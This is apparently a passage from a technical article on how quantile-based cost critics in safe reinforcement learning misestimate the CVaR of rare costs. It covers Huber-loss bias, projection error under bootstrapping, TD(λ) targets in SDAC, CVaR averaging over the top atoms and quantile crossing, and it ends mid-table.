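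Smoothing also reduces the variance of the estimate, from 19/n to about 15/n at κ = 1 and a mean of 1. With 30 returns, this reduction almost exactly offsets the squared bias, so the two losses have nearly the same mean squared error. With 300 returns, the Huber estimate has about three times the mean squared error of the pinball estimate, because the bias has not shrunk. The bias is also downward, which is the more dangerous direction for a cost limit.

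In *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment*, Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues (2024) observe that many implementations fix the Huber threshold κ at 1. They propose setting it from the data, as the difference between the noise levels of the predicted and target quantiles. In an option-hedging task that optimised CVaR at the 95 per cent level, an off-policy learner did best with κ at about 2, and their rule gave roughly that value. The experiment compared hedging results, so it does not show that the upper quantiles were accurate at κ = 2. But a rule of this kind scales κ with the costs, so dividing all the costs by 100 would leave the relative bias unchanged.

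More recent work tries to restore the lost spread. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, note that the Huber version loses the exact guarantees of quantile regression and that the learned distribution may collapse towards its mean. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Dual Expectile-Quantile Regression* (2023) raises the same objection. Zhang and colleagues add a correction to each target, in its simplest form r(2τ − 1), which raises atoms above the median, lowers those below it and leaves the mean unchanged. The size r decays during training and is not directly tied to the Huber bias, so the correction may not match the bias at any given time. Their evidence comes from off-policy agents with self-generated targets, where shrinkage towards the mean can compound from one step to the next.

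### Costs that are mostly zero

The variance formula requires a positive density at the quantile, which cost data often lack. In the earlier example, an episode costs 0 with probability 0.85, 10 with probability 0.10 and 50 with probability 0.05. The quantile function is flat at 0 up to τ = 0.85, jumps to 10, stays flat until 0.95 and jumps to 50. On a flat step, the quantile is easy to estimate because many returns have exactly that value. At a jump, no returns lie between the two values, so the density f is zero there and the formula gives an infinite variance.

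The estimate flips between the values on either side of the jump. With 30 returns, minimising the pinball loss at τ = 0.95 gives the second-largest return. This estimate is 50 in 45 per cent of batches and 10 in most of the others. More episodes would not stop the flipping, because the jump is exactly at 0.95. Even with 3,000 episodes, the estimate would be 50 only about half the time. If 6 per cent of episodes had a cost of 50, the true quantile would clearly be 50, but the estimate would still be 10 or lower in 46 per cent of batches of 30.

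The position of the jump also varies from state to state. Suppose the cost is either 0 or 50. The 0.95-quantile is 0 in a state where the risk of a cost of 50 is 4 per cent, but 50 in a state where the risk is 6 per cent. The CVaR at ε = 0.1 differs much less between the two states (20 and 30). If the states are similar, a network whose output changes gradually between them will set some atoms too high in the lower-risk state and too low in the higher-risk one.

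The Huber loss also smooths jumps in the quantile function of a single state. Suppose a collision costs 1 and happens in 10 per cent of episodes, so the true quantile is 0 below τ = 0.9 and 1 above it. With κ = 1, the minimiser is 0.39 at τ = 0.85 and 0.68 at τ = 0.95. The learned curve therefore rises gradually instead of jumping at τ = 0.9, and the atoms in the worst tenth are too low. If a collision costs 10 instead, the atom at τ = 0.95 is about 9.5, an error of 5 per cent.

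Discounting makes the steps in the return distribution less sharp. Collisions at different times add different amounts to the return, so the positive returns spread over a range of values, but the probability mass at zero remains.

### Thousands of transitions from 30 episodes

The full returns within an episode are strongly correlated because the return from a step without cost is γ times the return from the next step. One collision can therefore raise hundreds of targets.

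Survey statisticians use a formula for grouped data of this kind. For estimating an average, N episodes of T steps are worth about

NT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent observations, where ρ is the correlation between two steps of the same episode. Here the relevant average is the share of returns above a predicted quantile. For 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 300 independent observations out of 30,000, of which about 15 lie above the 0.95-quantile. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 60, with three above it.

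These correlations are only illustrative, and discounting reduces the actual correlations between distant steps. At γ = 0.99, a cost 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1 per cent of its value, so a long episode contains several stretches whose discounted costs barely overlap. This helps the critic in states that the agent visits throughout the episode, but much less at the start state, where the constraint applies, because an episode may visit that state only once.

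Correlation between transitions probably worsens under-coverage too, because the n in Bai and colleagues' result counts independent examples. A critic with 30 features and 30,000 transitions seems to have 1,000 examples per feature, but if those transitions carry only as much information as 300 independent ones, it effectively has ten per feature.

### Checking calibration

A simple test can measure these errors. For each fraction τ, take n held-out full returns Gₖ, observed from states sₖ, and compute the share that exceeds the critic's prediction:

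e(τ) = (1/n) · Σₖ 1[Gₖ > q(sₖ, τ)]

For a calibrated critic, e(τ), the fraction of returns above the predicted τ-quantile, is close to 1 − τ. If e(0.95) is 0.095 instead of 0.05, returns exceed the predicted 0.95-quantile nearly twice as often as they should.

The held-out data should be whole episodes, because neighbouring steps in an episode have overlapping cost returns, and training on some would leak information about the others. These episodes should also come from the policy whose costs the critic is meant to predict. Testing the critic on the next batch before training on it avoids collecting extra episodes, but the measured error then includes the effect of the policy update.

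A calibration test has to account for cost returns of exactly zero. If 85 per cent of returns are zero, a correct median prediction of 0 has only 15 per cent of returns above it, not 50. A predicted τ-quantile is correct if the share of returns strictly above it is at most 1 − τ and the share at or above it is at least 1 − τ. A network that outputs −0.001 instead of 0 would have every return above its median, so the test also needs a small tolerance around zero.

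Testing the calibration of a critic's 0.95-quantile takes many episodes. Even if the critic is perfectly calibrated, three or more of 30 start-state returns will exceed that quantile in 19 per cent of batches, so an observed rate of 10 per cent in a batch of that size is weak evidence of miscalibration. A standard power calculation shows that about 220 independent episodes are needed for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 9.5 per cent from 5 per cent. Few on-policy runs collect that many in one batch, but an experimenter can stop training at a checkpoint and gather them there.

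A critic can pass this test and still estimate CVaR poorly. The test averages over states, so too many returns above the prediction in some states can offset too few in others. It also does not measure how far the returns exceed the prediction. In the example with costs of 0, 10 and 50, exactly 5 per cent of returns lie above the 0.95 atom whether it predicts 11 or 49.

Published work comes close to such a check but does not supply one for cost critics. *Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (2024) notes that quantile regression alone does not guarantee coverage, and that reinforcement learning samples may not be independent. It adds a training objective that moves each predicted quantile of the reward return towards its nominal coverage while keeping the predicted range narrow. The paper acknowledges that the coverage guarantee may fail in reinforcement learning because it assumes sufficiently similar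 distributions. *DVPO* has a loss term that aligns the mean of each predicted tail with that of the target distribution. This term can improve the tails, but it does not measure coverage on new episodes.

The closest comparison for cost critics is off-policy. In *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) compare an IQN cost critic with one that assumes a normal distribution. They report that the normal approximation may underestimate cost, while the IQN version behaves more conservatively. A critic with badly calibrated quantiles can also produce a conservative policy, so this result does not show that the IQN critic is well calibrated. A literature search found no published exceedance rates for the upper quantiles of an on-policy cost critic.

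## Bootstrapping error in the cost tail

With enough full returns and the plain pinball loss, a critic's atoms approach the true quantiles. Bootstrapping removes this guarantee because the critic trains on its own atoms at the next state, which omit part of the distribution they represent. The omitted part never reaches earlier states, no matter how many episodes the agent collects. When costs are rare, every atom can end up at zero.

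### Backup and projection

The distributional Bellman backup takes the cost-return distribution at each possible next state, multiplies its values by γ and adds the immediate cost. It then mixes the resulting distributions, weighting each by its transition probability. If the next-state distributions are correct, the mixture is also correct.

A critic with M atoms cannot store that mixture, because two possible next states already give up to 2M different values, and the number grows with every further backup. The algorithm therefore applies a projection, which keeps only the M midpoint quantiles of the mixture and gives each a probability of 1/M. Quantile dynamic programming alternates exact backups with this projection. The version that learns from sampled transitions is quantile temporal-difference learning (QTD), the one-step training of the earlier sections.

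The projection replaces each of the distribution's M equal-probability slices with its median. In the top slice, it keeps a high cost only if that cost fills more than half the slice, meaning its probability exceeds 1/(2M). A single projection causes limited error, but a bootstrapping critic projects at every state, and each backup starts from the previous projection's output.

### Why next-state quantiles are not enough

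Suppose the critic has ten atoms, and s leads to state A with probability 0.6 and to state B with probability 0.4, with no immediate cost and no discount. From B, the cost return is 10 with probability 0.08 and otherwise 0, so B's top atom is 10 and the other nine are 0. All ten atoms at A are 0, which is correct whether A never leads to a cost or leads to a cost of 10 with probability 0.04.

In the first case, the cost return from s is 10 with probability 0.032, so its 0.95-quantile is 0. In the second, the probability is 0.056 and the 0.95-quantile is 10. The atoms at A and B are the same in both cases, so no rule for combining them can give the correct quantile in both. One-step training gives 0 in both cases, because B's top atom represents a probability of 0.1, which contributes only 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 at s, less than the 0.05 needed.

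Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues (2019), in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result about which statistics of the return can be bootstrapped without this kind of error. They call a set of statistics Bellman closed if its values at a state s can be computed from the immediate reward, the discount factor and the same statistics at the next states, using one formula that works in every environment. The mean is Bellman closed, so an ordinary critic can bootstrap without this kind of error. The first K moments together are also Bellman closed for any K, as with the mean and mean square when K = 2. Among finite sets of statistics that are expectations of some function of the return, essentially only moments are Bellman closed.

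Quantiles are not expectations of that kind, so the paper treats them separately. It compares two environments whose next states have identical quantiles. The rewards at the two equally likely next states are uniformly distributed in one environment and take only the quantile values in the other. The lowest quantile at the preceding state can therefore differ between the environments. A larger network would not help, because the paper's conclusion holds even for a critic that stores separate atoms for every state and knows the environment exactly.

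### A rare cost over 20 steps

An example episode has 20 steps, each of which independently costs 1 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. Costs are undiscounted, and the state includes the number of steps left. The total cost is 0 with probability 0.668, 1 with probability 0.272, 2 with probability 0.053 and 3 or more with probability 0.007.

The worst tenth of episodes consists of all episodes that cost 2 or more, which have probability 0.060, and enough of the episodes that cost 1 to make up the remaining 0.040. The first group contributes 0.1275 to the expected cost, which is the mean of 0.4 minus the 0.2725 from all episodes that cost 1. The second group contributes 0.0401. The CVaR at ε = 0.1 is therefore (0.1275 + 0.0401)/0.1, or about 1.68.

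Now train a critic with ten midpoint atoms on one-step targets, working back from the end:

1. With one step left, the cost is 0 with probability 0.98. The highest fraction is 0.95, so all ten atoms are 0.
2. With two steps left, the target is the immediate cost plus an atom from the state after it, and all of those are 0. The target is again 0 with probability 0.98, and all ten atoms are 0.
3. The same calculation repeats for all the remaining steps, so at the start of the episode every atom is still 0.

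The estimated CVaR is 0, so any positive cost limit appears satisfied. The critic's mean is also wrong, whereas an ordinary critic trained on the same one-step targets would learn the correct mean of 0.4. Rowland and colleagues use the same mechanism to show that quantile updates can prefer the wrong action. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/(4M) and 0 otherwise, while the other always gives half the first action's expected reward. All M atoms for the first action are 0, so the second looks better.

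Full-return targets do not have this problem. The total is at most 1 with probability 0.940, so the 0.95-quantile is 2, and the atoms at 0.75 and 0.85 are 1. The estimated CVaR is 2, which is too high by 0.32, because a single atom represents the top tenth of the distribution, which includes totals of both 1 and 2. The full-return estimate is also noisier. In batches of 30 observed totals, the 0.95-quantile is 2 or more in 54 per cent of batches and 1 in nearly all the others.

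Adding atoms changes the direction of the one-step error before reducing its size. With 32 atoms, the top fraction is 63/64, or 0.984, which is above 0.98, so the first backup sets the top atom to 1. This gives the event a probability of 1/32, or 3.1 per cent, when its true probability is 2 per cent. The next backup starts from this overestimate and sets a second atom to 1, which raises the estimate to 6.3 per cent, compared with a true probability of 4.0 per cent.

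Each of the first seven backups adds an atom at 1 in this way. The eighth gives a cost of at least 1 a probability of exactly 7.5/32, so any value from 0 to 1 minimises the next atom's loss. If that atom settles at 0, the number of atoms at 1 stays at seven for the remaining backups. The critic then assigns a probability of 22 per cent to an episode with any cost, while the true probability is 33 per cent. No atom ever reaches 2, because that requires a cost of at least 2 to have a probability above 1/64, and the backup gives it at most 0.02 × 7/32. The 32-atom critic therefore overestimates the CVaR in the last four steps of the episode and underestimates it at the start, where the constraint applies.

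The following CVaR estimates at the start assume unlimited data. The true value is 1.68.

| Atoms | One-step backups | Full returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 200 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

The two kinds of target agree with 200 atoms, but this depends on the risk per step. If 10 per cent of 1,000-step episodes contain a collision and the risk is the same at every step, the probability of a collision is about 0.0001 per step. A critic would then need about 4,750 atoms for even the first backup to reflect that risk.

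The error is often smaller in real tasks, because danger is visible in advance. Suppose that at one junction the agent turns into a risky area in 20 per cent of episodes, and then hits the first obstacle half the time. Before the junction, the probability of a collision is 0.1, which is above the 0.05 threshold for ten atoms, so the top atom reflects it. The error is largest when the risk is spread over many unpredictable events that are each unlikely, such as sensor faults or rare slips.

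An implicit quantile network has no fixed top fraction, so it can in principle represent a cost with a probability of 0.02 at fractions above 0.98. But only 2 per cent of the fractions it draws at random fall there, and the network has to fit the jump in cost at 0.98. Rowland and colleagues leave the analysis of implicit quantile networks to future work.

### What QTD converges to

*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proves that QTD converges with probability 1 for a tabular critic with finitely many states and a fixed policy. The proof needs weaker assumptions than those usually made for ordinary temporal-difference learning, because each atom's update is bounded.

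The limit is a fixed point of quantile dynamic programming, meaning a set of atoms that a backup followed by a projection leaves unchanged. These atoms may differ from the true quantiles. The theorem requires a discount factor below 1. With a factor just below 1, the ten atoms in the 20-step example would still converge to 0.

There may also be more than one limit. Dabney and colleagues' earlier proof of a single limit resolves every tie the same way, but sampled updates can settle anywhere in the range of valid quantiles, as at the eighth backup of the 32-atom critic. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) explains that each possible limit is the fixed point of its own projected backup, so a bound on the error of such a fixed point applies to each limit.

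An explicit bound comes from the 2019 paper. If immediate costs lie between −c_max and c_max, Rowland and colleagues show that the error of the learned quantiles, averaged over the M atoms, is at most

2 · c_max · (5 − 2γ) / ((1 − γ)² · M)

The bound is inversely proportional to the number of atoms, M, and rises steeply with the discount factor. For c_max = 1, it is 640/M at γ = 0.9 and 60,400/M at γ = 0.99. With 200 atoms and γ = 0.99, the bound is 302, but a cost return made of costs between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 100. The result therefore shows that the average error goes to zero as M grows, but it gives no useful guarantee at ordinary network sizes.

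The guarantee also concerns the average error over all atoms. The top tenth of atoms could hold the whole error, and the error of their mean would then be ten times the average. No comparable guarantee exists for single atoms. Rowland and colleagues construct, for every odd M, an environment in which the learned median is wrong by γ. One next state almost always yields 1 and another almost always yields −1, but each yields 0 with a probability just too small to affect the atoms. These missing zeros make the true median 0. Adding atoms corrects the estimate in any given environment of this kind, but the larger critic still fails in another.

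More atoms also bring more sampling noise. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, study tabular QTD with M atoms when every state is updated in each of T rounds. They prove that the largest error grows no faster than √(M/T), up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as the earlier result for simulated samples. If the projection error were actually proportional to 1/M and the noise to √(M/T), the best number of atoms would grow as the cube root of T, so doubling the atoms would be worthwhile only with eight times the data. This is a rough guide at most, because the rates are upper bounds on different kinds of error, and an on-policy learner visits states unevenly and changes its policy between rounds.

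Whatever targets the critic uses, the number of samples limits its accuracy. *Risk Estimation in a Markov Cost Process* (Thoppe, Prashanth and Bhat, 2023) proves that estimating the VaR, CVaR or variance of an infinite-horizon discounted cost to within δ takes at least on the order of 1/δ² samples, and gives a method that achieves this rate for CVaR and variance up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times the data. The lower bound for the mean is of the same order, so the tail needs more data because of the constant factor, which contains the 1/ε from the effective-sample argument. Bootstrapping can reduce the noise for a given amount of data by sharing information between states, but it cannot improve the rate.

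### The Huber loss under bootstrapping

With the quantile Huber loss at κ = 1, the first backup in the 20-step example puts the highest of the ten atoms at 0.28 instead of 0, because the gradient from a rare cost of 1 is proportional to its distance from the atom. But the loss also introduces a second error that grows with every backup.

A two-atom example shows how bootstrapping with the Huber loss can shrink the spread of a critic's estimates. Suppose that the cost return at some state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that a long stretch of states without costs or randomness leads up to it. Under the pinball loss, the atoms at τ = 0.25 and 0.75 are 0 and 1, and backups carry them unchanged to the start of the stretch. Under the Huber loss with κ = 1, they are 0.25 and 0.75 at that state and 0.375 and 0.625 one step earlier. The gap halves with each update and is about 0.001 after ten.

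If the two outcomes are 0 and 50, each atom moves inwards by a third of a unit per step, so the gap shrinks from 50 to 10 over 60 steps. Scaling costs up relative to κ therefore slows the collapse but does not stop it. With full-return targets, the Huber bias enters once because every state trains directly on observed returns.

Rowland and colleagues attribute this collapse to confusing statistics with samples. A Huber quantile summarises a distribution, and treating M of them as M outcomes produces a distribution that is too narrow. They add an imputation step, which finds a set of outcomes whose Huber quantiles equal the stored ones and builds the targets from those outcomes. They tested it on a chain of 15 states, where the agent advances with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns to the start. The imputed version had a much lower error than standard training with κ = 1. However, imputation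 requires solving an optimisation problem for each target, and the test used a table of values for a fixed policy.

### Mixing longer targets

Longer targets reduce the number of projections between a cost and the start of the episode. In the 20-step example, a ten-step target needs only two backups, but the ten-atom critic still ends with its top atom at 1. This is because the probability of a total of 2 or more after the second backup is 4.95 per cent, just below the 5 per cent needed to raise the top atom above 1.

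Kim and colleagues' safe distributional actor-critic (SDAC) combines n-step targets of all lengths into a TD(λ) target, giving the n-step target a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. This is easy with quantile regression because the pinball loss is an average over the target distribution. A weighted sum of losses against several distributions therefore equals one loss against their mixture, so the critic can train on the mixture.

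SDAC builds the mixture backwards along each recorded trajectory. With data from the current policy, the calculation at step t is:

1. Take the finished target for step t + 1, multiply its values by γ and add the cost at step t. This part contains all the longer targets and gets a weight of λ.
2. Take the critic's atoms at the next state, multiply them by γ and add the same cost. This is the one-step target, and it gets a weight of 1 − λ.
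3. Sort all the values together and add up their weights, which gives the cumulative distribution of the mixture.
4. Read off M′ evenly spaced quantiles, store them as the target for step t, and move on to step t − 1.

Without the last step, the list of values would grow along the trajectory. Kim and colleagues use 50 values for the targets and 25 atoms for the critic, so that the stored target loses less detail than the critic does.

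SDAC's replay buffer holds 100,000 transitions, most of them from earlier policies. SDAC therefore also multiplies the weight of the longer targets by the probability ratio for the recorded action in the first step of the recursion, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With fresh rollouts, the simple weights above apply. With λ = 1 and complete episodes, the on-policy target is the full return.

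The λ required depends on the tail. In the 20-step example with ten atoms, λ = 0.95 gives an estimated probability of 4.5 per cent at the start for a total cost of 2 or more, and the top atom stays at 1. At λ = 0.97, the value used in SDAC's experiments, the probability is 5.04 per cent and the top atom just reaches the correct value of 2. Both probabilities are calculated exactly, without the intermediate projection to M′ values. Complete returns make up 56 per cent of the mixture at λ = 0.97. In a 1,000-step episode, their share at the start is negligible, only about 5 per cent of the mixture contains more than 100 observed costs, and the rest still depends on the critic's own atoms.

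Kim and colleagues prove that repeated backups with the TD(λ) target converge to the true return distribution. The proof assumes distributions are represented exactly, so it would apply to a trained critic only if the critic had infinitely many atoms. With 25 atoms, the projection error remains, although it has fewer chances to accumulate.

Other multi-step targets differ mainly in the data they can use. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2018 method by Gruslys and others also mixes n-step distributions but only works with discrete actions. A 2021 method by Nam, Kim and Park builds the mixture by sampling, which allows continuous actions but requires on-policy data, which PPO collects anyway. Random sampling also helps in the tail, because a value with a weight of 1 per cent appears in 1 per cent of samples on average, while a small fixed set of quantiles may never include it. A 2022 method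 by Tang and others uses distributional temporal-difference errors instead of a target distribution. It can use old data, but it needs more memory as the number of steps grows.

### SDAC's experiments

SDAC constrains CVaR indirectly, by limiting the mean cost return plus a multiple of its standard deviation. This sum equals the CVaR only if the cost return is normally distributed. At SDAC's strictest setting, which corresponds to the worst quarter of outcomes, the multiple is 1.27. SDAC computes the mean and standard deviation from all the critic's atoms. The mean and mean square are Bellman closed, so two ordinary critics could learn them without projection error, as in an earlier trust-region method by Kim and Oh. Using atoms reintroduces that error. If every atom were at 0, as in the ten-atom example, SDAC's constraint value would also be 0.

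The evidence that longer targets reduce bias is indirect. Kim and colleagues trained SDAC with several values of λ on a task in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments. As λ increased, the cost exceeded its limit less often, which they attribute to lower bias in the constraint estimate. The reward also fell, which they attribute to higher variance. But any change that raised the estimated cost would reduce both violations and reward, whether or not the new estimate was more accurate. The experiment did not compare the critic's estimates with observed cost returns.

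The task is also a mild test of tail estimation, because its cost is a smooth function of the robot's distance to the nearest hazard. Almost every step near a hazard carries some cost, so there are no rare, all-or-nothing costs for the projection to erase.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does measure the error. It has two states, with normally distributed rewards, and compares the learned return distribution with the true one by Wasserstein distance. Averages over the last five values, with standard deviations in brackets, were:

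| λ | After 5 iterations | After 25 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.81 (0.17) | 2.84 (0.07) |
| 0.5 | 4.62 (0.19) | 2.06 (0.07) |
| 0.9 | 4.14 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.02) |
| 1 | 2.89 (0.77) | 1.11 (0.48) |

Learning was fastest at first with full returns but remained noisy, and λ = 0.9 had the lowest error at the end. The error at λ = 0 was still falling when the experiment stopped, so much of the difference comes from how slowly one-step targets spread information rather than from a permanent bias. Normally distributed rewards also lack the rare jumps that cause the largest projection errors.

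The main comparison used four Safety Gym tasks, in which a point-shaped or car-like robot reaches goals or presses buttons while avoiding hazards, with five random seeds per method. Under the strictest constraint setting, SDAC met the limit on all four tasks. On average it had 1.78 times fewer violations during training than the second-best method, and its rewards ranked in the middle or higher. CPO, one of the baselines, discards its data after each update. Counting violations over the whole of training favours methods that learn from fewer steps, so part of SDAC's advantage over CPO in violations may come from reusing data. On one of these tasks, SDAC took 8.0 hours to train for 5 million steps, while CPO took 2.6 hours.

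The second headline figure comes from three simulated legged robots, each with limits on body angle, body height and the timing of foot contacts. SDAC satisfied all the limits in 1.93 times fewer steps than the second-best method. In these runs the multiple of the standard deviation was zero, so the constraints applied to average costs and the result does not test tail estimates. Kim and colleagues credit much of the gain to a different part of SDAC. When a policy violates several limits at once, this part searches for a single update that reduces all the violations.

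A further test on one Safety Gym task separated the effect of the distributional critic from that of SDAC's other main change, a policy update that uses action values instead of advantages. With only the distributional critic, reward was similar to the full method's, but cost settled above the limit. With only the action values, cost fell quickly, but reward was the lowest of the variants. Kim and colleagues conclude that action values help satisfy the constraint and that distributional critics improve reward. These results give little support to the idea that SDAC is safer because its critic estimates the cost tail more accurately.

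## Computing CVaR from learned quantiles, and quantile crossing

The constraint uses a single CVaR value, so the algorithm has to average the critic's upper quantiles. Averaging adds error even when every quantile is exact.

### Averaging the top atoms

If k = εM is a whole number, a critic with M atoms estimates the CVaR as the average of its top k:

CVaR ≈ (1/k) · (θ_{M−k+1} + … + θ_M)

Since the atoms are midpoint quantiles, this is the midpoint rule for numerical integration, applied to the quantile function between 1−ε and 1.

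For exponential cost returns with mean 1, the τ-quantile is −ln(1−τ) and the true CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 3.30. A ten-atom critic has one atom in the worst tenth, at τ = 0.95, where the quantile, and so the CVaR estimate, is 3.00. A twenty-atom critic has two, at τ = 0.925 and 0.975, and their values of 2.59 and 3.69 average to an estimate of 3.14. With 100 atoms, ten lie in the tail and the estimate is 3.27.

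All three estimates are too low because this quantile function is convex, meaning it gets steeper as τ rises. A convex curve lies on or above its tangent at the midpoint of a slice, and the tangent's average over the slice is the midpoint value, so the curve's average is at least that large. A quantile function is steeper where the density is lower, so it is convex wherever the density falls as costs rise, as it usually does in a smooth upper tail. In such a tail the midpoint rule always underestimates CVaR, which makes the policy look safer than it is.

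A heavier tail makes the error larger and slower to shrink. The last column below is for cost returns that exceed x with probability 1/x², for x ≥ 1.

| Atoms in the worst tenth | Exponential (true CVaR 3.30) | Heavier tail (true CVaR 6.32) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 3.00 | 4.47 |
| 2 of 20 | 3.14 | 4.99 |
| 10 of 100 | 3.27 | 5.72 |

For the exponential distribution, the midpoint error is about 0.35 divided by the number of atoms in the tail. Even with one atom, it is well below the standard error of 0.80 from averaging the worst 3 of 30 episodes. But the midpoint error is the same in every batch, so averaging over batches does not reduce it.

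When costs are discrete, the CVaR estimate can be too high or too low. In the 20-step example, a single tail atom gave 2.00 when the true CVaR was 1.68. In the example with costs of 0, 10 and 50, the true CVaR is 30. A ten-atom critic has only one tail atom, which can settle anywhere from 10 to 50. A twenty-atom critic has two, at 10 and 50, and their average is 30.

If εM is not a whole number, the last atom in the tail needs a partial weight. A critic with 25 atoms, as in SDAC, has 2.5 atoms in the worst tenth. For the exponential, giving the third atom half weight gives a CVaR estimate of 3.15. Rounding down to two atoms gives 3.36, and rounding up to three gives 3.01.

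### Choosing fractions for an implicit quantile network

With an implicit quantile network, the algorithm must choose the fractions at which to evaluate the curve. In an off-policy method, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Refined Risk Management in Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Distributional Safety Critic*, draw K fractions uniformly from the top ε and average the outputs:

CVaR ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ q(s, a, τₖ), with each τₖ uniform between 1−ε and 1

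A state-only critic leaves out the action a. Averaged over many draws, this estimate equals the CVaR of the learned curve, so it has no midpoint error. A single calculation with K draws is noisy, however, because each draw gives a random cost from the worst tenth. The standard error is the standard deviation of those costs divided by √K. For the exponential, that is 1/√K, or 0.35 with 8 draws and 0.13 with 64. For the heavier tail in the table, the variance of the costs is infinite.

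The fractions can be evenly spaced instead of random. For the exponential, using the midpoints of ten equal slices of the top tenth gives a CVaR estimate with an error of 0.03, whereas ten random draws give a standard error of 0.32. Drawing one fraction at random from each slice gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 0.10.

Zhang and Weng use a third rule for the CVaR of rewards, where the bad tail is the lower one. They draw fractions from that tail, sort them and multiply each gap between neighbours by the quantile at the gap's upper end. Since quantiles rise with τ, this overestimates the reward CVaR, so a policy can appear to meet a constraint that keeps the CVaR above a floor when it doesn't. If exponentially distributed costs are treated as negative rewards, the rule with N fractions underestimates the true cost CVaR by (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N on average. With ten fractions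 the average estimate is 3.01, hardly better than the estimate from a single midpoint atom.

Whichever rule the algorithm uses, the CVaR estimate depends heavily on the upper end of the learned quantile curve. For the exponential distribution, quantile fractions above 0.99 contribute 17 per cent of the CVaR at ε = 0.1, but uniform training draws rarely fall there.

A mistake in notation can change the CVaR estimate more than the choice of integration rule. McCarthy and colleagues define α as the fraction of worst outcomes, but their integral for the CVaR runs from α to 1. Taken literally at α = 0.1, that integral averages the worst 90 per cent of outcomes, which gives 1.11 instead of 3.30 for the exponential distribution.

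### Where crossing comes from

Both computations assume that the critic's quantiles rise with τ. Quantile crossing occurs when the critic predicts a smaller value at a higher τ than at a lower one. The atoms at high τ are then no longer the ones with the highest values.

*Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) attributes quantile crossing to estimation error in a finite sample and to models that cannot represent the true quantiles, so that their best fit crosses even with unlimited data. For instance, two straight lines with different slopes must cross if the inputs range widely enough.

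When a state's atoms are stored separately in a table, crossings tend to correct themselves. If a higher-fraction atom lies at or below a lower-fraction one, each pinball-loss update raises it relative to the other by at least the step size times the difference between their fractions. Repeated updates therefore move the two atoms back into order. The correction can be slow, because neighbouring atoms out of 200 differ in fraction by only 0.005. In a network, training on one state can also undo the correction at other states, because the shared layers shift the atoms there by unequal amounts.

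*Non-crossing quantile regression for deep reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Wang and Feng, 2020) reports severe crossing early in the training of QR-DQN on the Atari game Breakout, and worse crossing with smaller samples. *Non-decreasing Quantile Function Network with Efficient Exploration for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that crossing can persist, as it did in an IQN on Breakout after 50 million training frames. Both results are off-policy and concern reward. An on-policy cost critic trains on a small new batch in every round, so it may be at least as prone to crossing.

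Combining several critics can create quantile crossings even when no individual critic has any. McCarthy and colleagues guide exploration by taking the mean of the critics' predictions at each quantile and subtracting β times their standard deviation. Suppose one critic predicts 5 and 6 for two neighbouring quantiles and another predicts 5 and 10. The means are 5 and 8 and the standard deviations are 0 and 2, so with β = 2 the combined quantiles are 5 and 4, which cross.

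Quantile crossing affects the CVaR estimate, because CVaR depends on which atoms are treated as the highest, but it leaves the bootstrapping targets unchanged. One-step training uses the next state's atoms as an unordered set.

### Sorting the atoms

Suppose the last three of ten atoms, ordered by quantile fraction, are 7, 6 and 5, and the other seven are below 4. At ε = 0.2, the CVaR estimate is the average of the last two atoms, 6 and 5, which is 5.5. Sorting the atoms by value first makes the last two 6 and 7 and raises the estimate to 6.5. At ε = 0.1, sorting raises the estimate from 5 to 7.

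Sorting the atoms never lowers the CVaR estimate, because it selects the k largest, and their average is at least as high as that of any k atoms, including the top k by index. The same argument applies when the last atom has only partial weight.

Chernozhukov and colleagues call this operation rearrangement. They define it by feeding uniformly random fractions into the estimated curve and taking the quantiles of the outputs. An IQN's bootstrap targets are random outputs of this kind, so sorting makes the CVaR consistent with the distribution the critic already trains on. But sorting only the outputs for fractions in the top ε doesn't change their average, so the algorithm has to evaluate the network at fractions across the whole range from 0 to 1, sort the outputs and average the largest ε share.

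Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the sorted curve is never further from the true quantile curve than the original in average absolute error, root-mean-square error or largest error. In simulations modelled on the earnings of Vietnam veterans, sorting cut the largest error by 14 per cent and the average absolute error by 3 per cent. For non-veterans, a larger group, the reductions were 2 per cent and zero.

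The theorem applies to the error over the whole curve, so sorting can still make the tail average less accurate. Suppose that the true values of the last three atoms above are 4, 5 and 6, and that the other seven atoms are exact. The unsorted predictions 7, 6 and 5 have absolute errors of 3, 1 and 1. After sorting, each error is 1, so the curve as a whole is closer to the truth. But the true CVaR at ε = 0.2 is 5.5 by the midpoint rule, and the estimate rises from 5.5 before sorting to 6.5 after it.

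Such overcorrection is most likely when the gaps between the true quantiles are small relative to the noise in the atoms. If ten atoms should all be 5 but have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the two with the highest indices average 5 over many repetitions, while the two largest average 6.27. Atoms in a network share layers, so their errors are correlated, which probably makes the effect smaller. This upward bias makes a cost constraint stricter, but it can also hide a downward error elsewhere in the critic.

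Isotonisation is a gentler correction that replaces the learned atoms with the closest non-decreasing sequence in squared error, so each run of out-of-order atoms takes the run's average.

| Method | Last three atoms | CVaR at ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.2 | At ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By index | 7, 6, 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
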